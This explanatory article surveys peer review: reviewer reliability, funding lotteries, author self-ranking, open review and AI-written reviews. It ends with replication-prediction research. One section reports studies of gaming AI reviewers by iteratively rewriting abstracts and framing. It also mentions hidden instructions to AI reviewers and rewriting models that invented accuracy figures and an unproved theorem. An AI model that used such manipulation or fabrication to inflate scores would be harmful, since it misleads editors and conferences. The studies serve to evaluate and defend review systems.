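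Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. This is plausible, but the narrow range of scores among accepted papers probably explains part of the result. Citations also mainly reflect significance, so a reviewer who rewarded rigour could do a good job and still fail to predict them. Reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because clear papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to cite.

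Grant panels have a harder task, since they judge work that nobody has done yet. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Svege examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, with averages between 0.50 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only about 3 percent of the disagreement. Most of the disagreement was specific to the application or unexplained, so retraining reviewers would probably not help much.

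Studies disagree about whether panel scores predict later output, even when they use the same data. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha analysed more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications, even after they adjusted for the applicant's record and institution. A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better and found that the scores were poor predictors of which projects would be productive.

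Both analyses can be right. Across a hundred thousand grants, a weak relationship shows up clearly in the averages but is still little help in choosing between two similar applications. The reanalysis also covers a narrower range of scores, which would weaken the relationship, but a funder with money for one application in ten has to choose within that range. Neither analysis could show what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

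### How people game reviewers

The most direct way to game peer review is to control who writes the review. In 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers from the *Journal of Vibration and Control* after uncovering a review ring centred on a researcher in Taiwan. The ring used invented and borrowed identities and as many as 130 email accounts to review its members' papers. Conferences often let reviewers bid for the papers they want to read, so friends can arrange to review one another's work without false identities. The 2026 rules of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbid even tacit arrangements of this kind, but such arrangements leave little evidence.

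Authors can also write for reviewers' tastes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same scientific content got lower ratings when its English sounded non-native. They also cite a conference where reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors, with 63 percent higher odds of recommending acceptance. An author can therefore gain by polishing the prose or, where names are visible, by adding a well-known colleague. Length may also help, since a randomised trial presented at the Peer Review Congress found that people rating the quality of reviews were biased towards longer ones. Clear prose makes a paper more useful, but it can also hide a weak result.

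A third approach is to submit more often. Su and Su warn in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that noisy scores encourage authors to submit borderline papers and hope for lucky reviews. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper exactly at the cutoff has a 40 percent chance of acceptance. If its authors try three similar conferences with independent reviewers, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent.

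Reviewers have their own reasons to cut corners, particularly at conferences that require authors to review in return for submitting. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 of these reviewers had broken a ban on using AI in their reviews. Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that 22.5 percent of respondents under the ban admitted in an anonymous survey to using a language model. "Human" review scores may therefore already be partly machine-made.

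### Drawing lots

Funders can use a partial lottery when experts can't reliably rank applications near the cutoff. A panel rejects the weak applications, may fund a few outstanding ones outright, and draws lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. The Volkswagen Foundation tried a version from 2017, and the British Academy adopted one for its small grants in 2022. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when it can't separate applications at the funding line. It estimates a range of plausible ranks for each application, and applications whose ranges cross that line can enter the draw.

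Published results mostly concern how applicants respond to lotteries. In a 2020 survey of Explorer Grant applicants, 63 percent of the 126 respondents accepted the lottery for those grants and 25 percent opposed it. Only 40 percent supported it for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application, which weakens the claim that lotteries save applicants' time. The British Academy has reported a more diverse group of applicants and award-holders since it began using a draw, but a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the draw's effect. A funder would have to follow the projects for years to find out whether the research is any better.

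Funding lotteries change which parts of the application process are worth gaming. If 40 applications pass the panel and the funder draws 10 at random, each has a 25 percent chance, and polishing an application beyond the panel's entry standard gains nothing. But an applicant with two applications in the draw has a 44 percent chance of at least one grant, so the funder has to limit applications per person. The incentive to game also shifts to the panel's entry standard.

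A lottery makes no use of what the panel knows about the applications in the draw. If Fang and colleagues are right about the top of the range, the funder loses little. If the relationship Li and Agha found also holds there, the draw will on average select somewhat less productive projects than the panel would have. Some funders may accept that loss to give unusual proposals a better chance.

### Asking authors to rank their own papers

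Authors know their papers better than any reviewer does, but they have a reason to exaggerate. To avoid this problem, the statistician Weijie Su's isotonic mechanism asks an author with several submissions only to rank them from best to worst, before seeing any reviews. The conference then changes the review scores as little as possible to make them fit the ranking.

Suppose papers A, B and C have raw scores of 6, 7 and 4, and the author ranks them A, B, C. The adjusted scores *r* minimise

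(*r*<sub>A</sub> − 6)² + (*r*<sub>B</sub> − 7)² + (*r*<sub>C</sub> − 4)², subject to *r*<sub>A</sub> ≥ *r*<sub>B</sub> ≥ *r*<sub>C</sub>

The raw scores put B above A, which contradicts the author's ranking. The smallest correction is to give A and B their average, so the adjusted scores are 6.5, 6.5 and 4. If the author had ranked them B, A, C, the raw scores would not have changed. The total is 17 either way, so an author can move points between papers but can't add to the total.

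Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proves that authors do best by ranking their papers honestly, under three assumptions. The author must know the true order of the papers. The errors in the scores must follow the same distribution for every paper. The author's benefit must be the sum, over the papers, of a convex function that never decreases with the score. Convexity means that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. Honesty is the best policy because a false ranking tends to force more averaging of the scores, and an author with convex benefits prefers uneven scores to averaged ones.

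Acceptance decisions break the convexity assumption, because points above the cutoff add little for the author. Suppose the cutoff is 6.5, B is the best paper, and the author wants as many acceptances as possible. The honest ranking B, A, C leaves A at 6, B at 7 and C at 4, so only B gets in. The false ranking A, B, C averages A and B to 6.5 each, so both get in. Authors don't know the scores when they rank, but they may guess that a strong paper can lose some points to a borderline one and still be accepted.

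*Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) finds that convexity fails for acceptance but looks realistic for best-paper awards, where the chance of winning rises faster as the score increases. If each author may nominate only one paper, honesty is the author's best strategy even without convexity.

In the first large trial, at ICML in 2023, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adjusted one randomly chosen review score per paper and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the error, and reduced it more when authors had ranked more papers. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mean squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two submissions. This shows that authors can help predict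 other reviewers' scores, which isn't quite the same as predicting quality.

Authors' rankings also predicted citations. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,527 of the papers for 16 months. Those that authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. Among authors with several accepted papers, the top-ranked paper averaged 27 citations and the bottom-ranked 14. Sorting by final review score gave a smaller gap, 26 against 18, that could be due to chance. Authors may promote their favourites more, which would also raise citations, but the result held after adjusting for self-citation and for how early a preprint appeared.

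Authors in the trial were told that their rankings would not affect decisions, and only 59 percent said they would probably give the same ranking if the rankings counted. The assumption that authors know the true order is also doubtful. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors at NeurIPS disagreed about the relative merit of their joint papers about a third of the time.

ICML used the rankings cautiously in 2026. Su and Su explain that when the adjusted and raw scores differ a lot, the conference alerts the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews, without revealing whether the author thought the score too high or too low. The chair can then recheck the reviews or find another reviewer. To combine co-authors' rankings, ICML averages the scores they produce, the method that reduced error most in the pilot studies. But averaging does not generally guarantee that ranking honestly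 is an author's best strategy, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, so ICML gave up some of the theoretical protection against dishonest rankings in exchange for accuracy. Authors with a single submission have nothing to rank, and if longer rankings bring better scores, some authors may submit filler papers to lengthen theirs.

### Publishing first and reviewing in the open

Journals can also publish a paper first and let reviewers assess it publicly afterwards. The biology journal *eLife* has come close to this since 2023. Its editors still choose which papers to send for review, but the journal publishes every reviewed paper with its reviews, without accepting or rejecting it. A short assessment rates the importance of the findings, from "useful" to "landmark", and the strength of the evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional".

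Publishing papers and their reviews on a website removes one reason for a single score. A printed programme has limited space, so a conference has to rank every paper on one scale and set a cutoff. A website has room for a paper whose idea is important but whose evidence is incomplete, and readers can see both judgements. They can also see when reviewers disagree, which an average score hides. Later reviewers can add corrections, which suits work whose value becomes clear slowly.

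People who hire and fund researchers must choose among them, and many want a number to help. Clarivate stopped giving *eLife* an impact factor because the journal no longer made publication depend on reviewers' approval. Researchers at institutions that count impact factors therefore have a reason to publish elsewhere. If evaluators use downloads or social-media attention instead, researchers will have a reason to raise those numbers. Su and colleagues warn in their 2026 rejoinder that popularity, personal networks and coordinated promotion can distort open review too. They also argue that an average reader can't reliably assess every new paper without some filter.

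*Publishing Without Journals* proposes an open archive in which reviewers sign their reviews. Signed reviews would make favours easier to trace, but they might discourage junior researchers from criticising powerful colleagues. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that only 5.6 percent of reviews are signed at one ecology journal that lets reviewers choose whether to sign.

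## Reviews and scores written by language models

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and writes a review, a score or both. It can do this quickly and for under a dollar per paper, which makes it attractive to conferences that are short of reviewers. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 round. An AI reviewer's reviews can be useful even if its scores aren't reliable enough to decide which papers to accept, because an author can ignore a bad comment but not a rejection caused by a bad score.

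### From a paper to a score

A program usually first converts the paper into a form the model can read, which may lose some content. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) gave models the text and tables of each paper but only the captions of its figures.

The model receives the paper and a prompt, the written instructions for the task. The prompt used in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) lists criteria such as soundness, clarity and originality. The model has to write a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors, and then rate the paper from 1 to 10, where 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

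A language model writes a review one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations of the text so far. It produces the rating the same way, not with a formula that adds up the strengths and subtracts the weaknesses. Because the choices involve some chance, the same paper can get a different rating if the model reviews it again.

Small changes in what a model is asked can also change its scores. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's median estimate of a paper's percentile was 65 when it gave only the percentile, and 55 when it gave a rating first.

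### What readers think of the reviews

The largest trial so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper.

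The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so the pilot is evidence only about their usefulness. Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, and rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest differences were 0.67 for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising points that nobody had considered. Respondents rated human reviews better on the other three criteria, judging the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, to contain technical errors of their own, and to include wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

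Committee members saw AI and human reviews as complementary. About 47 percent agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

The survey probably makes the AI reviews look somewhat better than they are. People chose whether to respond, and authors supplied 65 percent of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29 percent of those about AI reviews. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps because a review with no recommendation couldn't get their paper rejected. The bias towards longer reviews mentioned earlier may also have helped the AI reviews. In a trial presented at NeurIPS, reviews padded with useless text averaged 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

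### A comparison with paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with a stronger set of human reviews. The 134 human reviews, covering 124 papers, came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. In a survey of 74 authors, 88 percent called their review high or very high quality.

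Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under two conditions. In one, it had only the manuscript and the instructions the human reviewers received. In the other, it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which review of each paper was better. It first listed the topics relevant to the paper, so that a review wouldn't lose for not discussing figures when the paper had none.

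An AI judge may prefer AI reviews simply because of their style. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. A judge may also overrate fluent comments that are generic or have little basis in the paper, so King and Worthington checked each review's claims against the manuscript. They also asked former editors of major journals to judge a sample of the review pairs.

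*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an AI judge and former editors each preferred the AI review in a large majority of cases. The editors' verdict is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a language model's preferences. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

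The comparison still favours broad coverage. A human reviewer who spends two pages on the one flaw that undermines a paper could lose on most of the listed topics. This may be fair for rapidPeer, which tells reviewers to be comprehensive and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. But a review that explains the fatal flaw is more useful to an editor choosing among submissions. King and Worthington also did not measure whether following the AI's advice improved authors' papers.

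Other comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were written by AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

Judging each criticism separately reduces the advantage of a long review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature*-family journals. By these ratings, an agent built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent and the top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2 percent.

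### Errors that reviewers miss

People who compare two reviews may not notice a problem that both reviewers missed. Researchers can measure this by planting an error in a paper and counting how often reviewers find it. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from journals including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four models caught between 17.0 and 60.5 percent of the flaws. The weakest model would be a poor safeguard, but human reviewers may be no better. In the medical trial described earlier, they found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses.

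Hamroun also had the models review the original articles, and 75.6 percent of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. He takes this to mean that the models are too harsh, because the articles had already passed review at leading journals. This is weak evidence of error, since reviewers often ask for major changes to papers that journals go on to publish. The differences between models are stronger evidence. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of the articles, and another did so for all of them.

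### Does a model repeat its own score?

A journal that relied on AI scores would want the same paper to get roughly the same score each time. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 study of whether AI scores are consistent, by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland. They had each model review each of 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5 percent of papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the figure was in the low thirties.

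The 56.5 percent is the share of papers whose score stayed the same in all ten runs, although Voss's headline calls it "drift". Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. If every paper were equally stable, a model that gave each paper its usual score in 94.5 percent of runs would produce about this result, since 0.945¹⁰ is about 0.57. If some papers were less stable than others, the average share of runs giving the usual score would be lower. Most changes were small. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5 to 100 percent of papers.

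Other studies, using different models, found that scores were less stable. Hatzel and colleagues used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for language-processing research that rates papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. They tested four models whose weights are publicly available, and for 40.5 percent of papers, the scores from three identical runs did not all match. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had each of its models review ten papers ten times. The scores for a given paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1.24 points, depending on the model.

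Averaging repeated runs reduces this random variation cheaply. The average of four independent runs has half the standard deviation of one run, and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) puts the cost of its reviews at about 6 cents each. But averaging can't remove an error that a model makes every time.

Switching models can change the verdicts more than rerunning the same model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, GPT-6 Sol put 7 of 24 papers on the accept side, while GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, put 1 there. A conference that updated its model halfway through reviewing could therefore change its standards without meaning to.

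*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* gave the same 150 papers to six models. Four models rated 80 to 99 percent of the papers as at least a weak accept, and the other two rated only 7 to 17 percent that highly. A conference could correct for leniency by accepting a fixed share of papers instead of using a fixed cutoff. But the models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. For the pairs at the low end, the choice of model would have a large effect on which papers a conference accepted, even if it accepted the same number.

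### How well AI scores match human scores

Baumann and colleagues compared AI and human scores in two datasets. One contained 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, of which detection software classified 15,899, or 21 percent, as entirely AI-generated. For the other, they had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers.

In the 60-paper sample, AI scores correlated with human scores at 0.15, about the same as the correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper (0.14). Baumann and colleagues count the low correlation against the AI reviewers, but by the same reasoning as for the NeurIPS committees, even a perfect measure of what the human reviewers had in common would correlate with any one of them at only about 0.37. GPT-5.1 reached 0.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.12, which was not clearly different from zero. All these figures are rough because the sample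 is so small.

The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49, which shows much more agreement than there was among the human reviewers. The models may both have recognised something real about the papers, or they may have made the same mistakes. They also gave higher scores than the human reviewers, although the prompt told them to keep "incredibly high standards". The average score was 7.3 from GPT-5.1, 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from the human reviewers.

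A larger study, Mueller's *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), supports the more favourable reading of single scores. It examined 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences and found that an individual model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did. But agreement between human reviewers is a weak standard. In the data that Hatzel and colleagues used, the best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points on the five-point scale, while guessing 2.5 for every paper would have missed by 0.68.

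### Predicting which papers get in

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well the two kinds of score predicted ICLR's final decisions. They used AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every accepted paper scored higher than every rejected one.

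Suppose three accepted papers scored 8, 6 and 5, and two rejected papers scored 6 and 3. Pairing each accepted paper with each rejected one gives six pairs. The accepted paper has the higher score in four pairs, the same score in one and the lower score in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75.

Among the 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review, the average human score predicted acceptance decisions with an AUC of 0.822, and the average AI score with an AUC of 0.710. The human scores also influenced those decisions. If an area chair rejects a paper because it received three low scores, those scores count as accurate whether or not the paper was bad. The gap is therefore less informative than it looks, though Baumann and colleagues present it as a drawback of relying on AI reviews.

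Reviewers submitted the AI-generated reviews through the ordinary process, so they fed into the same decisions. However, area chairs may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written. Some reviewers may also have let a model write the text but picked the rating themselves, so the AI figure may not reflect AI scoring alone.

Part of the gap arises because most of the reviews were human, so the human average was often based on more reviews and was less noisy. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed to 0.798 against 0.751. The average of all reviews did better than either kind alone, at 0.879. AI-generated reviews may therefore add some information, but an average of every score that went into a decision would tend to predict it well anyway.

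### Many reviewers with the same blind spots

Conferences use several reviewers partly because one may notice what another misses, and partly because independent errors tend to cancel out. If AI reviewers make the same errors, adding more of them helps much less. Suppose each of *k* reviewers is equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Averaging their scores is then worth as much as averaging the scores of

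*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With ρ at 0, eight reviewers are worth eight. With ρ at 0.3 they are worth 2.6, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3.

Mueller found roughly this in practice. Panels of eight language models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, fewer than the roughly four per paper at ICLR 2026, though the panels cost a tiny fraction as much. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. The written reviews had bigger gaps, with all eight models together missing 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. Mueller tried six remedies, including a wider mix of models and discouraging conformity, but none both made the models' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores.

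Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human reviews, which they call a "hivemind effect". They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its language and meaning, and measured how close the embeddings were. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two human reviews. The gap widened, to 0.84 against 0.66, when the comparison covered only the weaknesses and questions, so the standard opening sections can't explain it. The AI reviews also shared a prompt and a format, which would make them more alike. Stock phrases were common, and "How does the method handle" appeared in 22 percent of Claude's reviews.

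The effect was much weaker among reviews actually submitted to ICLR. When Baumann and colleagues compared only reviews of similar length, pairs of AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.480, against 0.471 for pairs of other reviews. If the similarities are normally distributed, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews only about 54 percent of the time. Baumann and colleagues also acknowledge that similar language can express different criticisms.

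Some AI systems do catch different errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones six reviewing systems caught. Correlations between the systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so several systems together would catch more errors than one. This is compatible with Mueller's result, because models that find different mistakes may still favor the same kinds of papers.

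Shared errors also make gaming easier. Baumann and colleagues point out that a trick may work on one human reviewer and fail on the next. If many journals use similar models, an author who finds a weakness in one model can exploit it almost everywhere.

### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

Some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid. Rewriting the visible text is harder to police because authors are supposed to revise their papers, and many already use AI to do it.

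Baumann and colleagues tested a simple way to game AI reviewers, which they call paper laundering. They gave a language model the full source of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper to score higher. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents and involved no new experiments. Across 60 papers, four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. The gain is smaller than the typical variation between two AI reviews of the same paper, so an individual author might not notice it, but it could still push a borderline paper over a cutoff.

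The model was prompted to address every weakness and add missing content, and it sometimes did so by making things up. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. One had gained a section of invented accuracy figures, and another contained a new theorem with no proof. The 0.45-point gain therefore reflects some fabrication as well as better presentation.

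Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only a paper's abstract, about 3.5 percent of the text. One strategy was to reword the abstract without changing its meaning, another was to write a new one from a summary of the paper, and a third was to exaggerate the paper's contributions. For each strategy, a program usually tried 20 versions over five rounds and kept the one with the best average score from an AI reviewer. The process cost about a dollar and took five minutes.

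Li and colleagues compared eight AI reviews of each original paper with eight of the rewritten version and counted a success only if the score rose by a statistically significant amount. At least one of the three strategies worked for about 38 percent of 80 rejected conference papers. Chance explains some of these successes. With three independent tests at the 5 percent level, about 14 percent of papers would pass at least one even if rewriting did nothing. The average gains of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini include only the successes, so they overstate what a typical author could expect.

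The rewritten abstracts also raised scores from models and prompts that Li and colleagues hadn't used to develop them, so an author can raise a paper's score without knowing which model a conference uses.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let a program change more of the paper, but not its evidence. The program could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the methods and the analysis of results without changing the facts. It couldn't change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. After each round, it read new AI reviews, chose strategies to answer them and kept the revision only if the reviews improved. After at most eight rounds, scores had risen by an average of 1.21 points, and 75.1 percent of papers had gained at least one point.

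Reframing the paper worked better than polishing its prose. The program kept 49 percent of the revisions that repositioned the paper among earlier work, but only 28 percent of those that polished the text. Revisions also added praise more easily than they removed criticism. The reviewer described greater strengths in 86 percent of rounds, but more serious weaknesses in 32 percent. Scores sometimes rose even when the criticism got harsher.

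Better presentation had a limited effect on papers with real gaps in their experiments, such as tests on only one dataset. Their scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, which is close to the acceptance threshold, so borderline papers are the most likely to benefit.

### Smaller effects with a control group

Hatzel and colleagues found much weaker effects. Their program revised each of the 984 papers ten times in response to AI reviews, with instructions to make only superficial changes. Scores rose for 36 percent of papers and fell for 22 percent. They also scored the unedited papers repeatedly to see how much scores change by chance, and 27 percent of scores rose while 28 percent fell. The 36 percent figure therefore greatly overstates the effect of rewriting.

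A looser prompt, based on the one from Baumann and colleagues, produced no clear gain. A third prompt, which allowed the program to fabricate evidence, did no better than the superficial edits. The program rarely fabricated evidence and mostly added material about methods. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training held it back, or that the additions introduced inconsistencies that the next review penalised.

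| | What could change | What was off limits | Which version counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | The whole main text | Removing figures or tables, changing the appendix | The only rewrite | Average gain of 0.45 points out of 10 |
| Li and colleagues | The abstract | Everything else | The best found by each of three strategies | Significant gain for about 38% of papers |
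| Yang and colleagues | Framing and wording | Data, figures, tables, equations and proofs | The best of up to eight rounds | Average gain of 1.21 points out of 10 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Superficial features of the text | Changes of substance | The last of ten rounds | 36% of scores up, 22% down |

How each study chose its final version probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues discarded revisions that didn't raise the score, while Hatzel and colleagues kept each round's edits whether or not the score rose. Yang and colleagues also tested a single rewrite in the style of Baumann and colleagues, which gained only 0.25 to 0.33 points. Repeatedly revising and keeping only what raises the score seems to matter more than any one rewrite. But picking the highest of several noisy scores partly rewards luck, so some of the gain will be noise unless new reviews confirm the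 final version's score.

All four studies used reviewers weaker than the best models of late 2026, so an author might gain less today. But better models can also write better revisions. Baumann and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 raised scores more than GPT-5.1 did, whichever model was reviewing.

### When a rewrite is a real improvement

A rewrite can raise a paper's score without gaming the metric. A clear paper is more useful than a confusing one, and reviewers are supposed to judge clarity, so an AI reviewer is working properly when it raises its clarity score for a better explanation.

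It is more suspicious when a new abstract raises scores for the soundness of the research, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The methods and results were the same, and the reviewer had access to both. The higher scores could still be legitimate if the old abstract had led the reviewer to misinterpret the paper. But a reviewer that needs a better abstract to judge the experiments correctly is relying too much on the authors' summary.

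An example from Yang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell informative wording from spin. An AI reviewer had criticised a paper for using only two datasets. After a rewrite described them as "complementary data regimes", the reviewer listed this as a strength, and the overall score rose from 3 to 6. The new phrase is true and relevant if the datasets test the method under different conditions, but it is spin if they were simply the data available. Either way, the paper still has only two datasets, so a careful reviewer might soften the criticism but shouldn't drop it.

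Inventing results does not improve a paper, even if it raises the score. Other changes are harder to classify. Baumann and colleagues concede that one rewrite seemed reasonable when it added a section on societal impact to a paper about making undetectable deepfakes. Hatzel and colleagues note that many of the superficial edits reorganised the text, which can make a paper substantially better.

To separate real improvement from gaming, experts could rate the original and the rewrite without knowing which is which. If the AI score rose by 1.2 points and the experts' score by 0.3, most of the AI score's gain would probably come from gaming. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study of this kind. The experts would have to check the evidence carefully, since human reviewers also reward polished prose.

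Even harmless rewriting could cause problems if everyone did it. Conferences accept a limited number of papers, so equal gains for all authors would leave the ranking unchanged, but the papers could become more alike. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, the average similarity between the openings of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting. Authors with an unusual way of presenting their work would then have to choose between keeping it and matching the style that AI reviewers reward.

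## Machine predictions of which findings replicate

Most tests of AI reviewers compare a model's assessment of a paper with people's assessments of it. Replication is a firmer test because researchers ask the same question again with new data, and whether the finding reappears doesn't depend on what reviewers thought of the paper.

The largest effort to predict replication automatically was Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), which began in 2019, funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The New York Times (2026) reports that Adam Russell, the DARPA programme manager who had the idea, imagined a kind of credit score for science that people could use to check whether a finding was solid enough to base a policy on.

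According to the Center for Open Science's *SCORE* overview, the program's main objective was to build algorithms that could give each research claim a confidence score, so that people could find the claims most in need of checking. The Center, a nonprofit that coordinated the replications, sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, covering fields such as economics, psychology, education and criminology.

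### Half the findings held up

SCORE's researchers attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 of these papers. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) counted a replication as successful if its result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By this standard, 151 of the claims (55.1 percent) replicated. Counted by paper, the rate was 49.3 percent.

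The rate by claim was higher than the rate by paper because some papers contributed several claims, and papers with more tested claims tended to have more success replicating. Suppose one paper has four claims that all replicate, and two other papers have one claim each that fails. The rate is 67 percent by claim (four of six) but 33 percent by paper (one of three). Counting by claim makes sense if each claim is an independent test, but it gives a paper too much weight if its claims tend to replicate or fail together. Tyner and colleagues therefore also calculated a rate that gave each paper a total weight of one, divided among its claims.

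Effects also shrank. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

Replication is a firmer standard than opinion, but still noisy. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success, which gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite verdict. This noise limits how accurate any predictor can appear. If one replication in ten gave the wrong verdict, a program whose predictions were all correct would score only 90 percent.

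### Forecasts by people

SCORE collected human forecasts in two ways. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and then traded contracts that paid out according to the result of a replication. If a contract pays $1 when a claim replicates, a trader who thinks the chance is 80 percent expects to gain 20 cents by buying at 60 cents. Such purchases raise the price, and the organisers read the final price as the group's estimate of the probability that the claim would replicate. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim under a set procedure, and the organisers combined the members' estimates mathematically.

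The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76 and 78 percent for the two human methods, but these are each method's best result. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports a median accuracy of 73 percent for Replication Markets (range 68 to 76) and 68 percent for repliCATS (range 59 to 78). The forecasts were checked against only 37 replications, so chance alone could easily shift either median by 15 points. Still, the results fit the record of earlier markets, which had predicted 73 percent of 104 replications correctly, according to *Replication Markets* (2020).

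### What the three machine systems read

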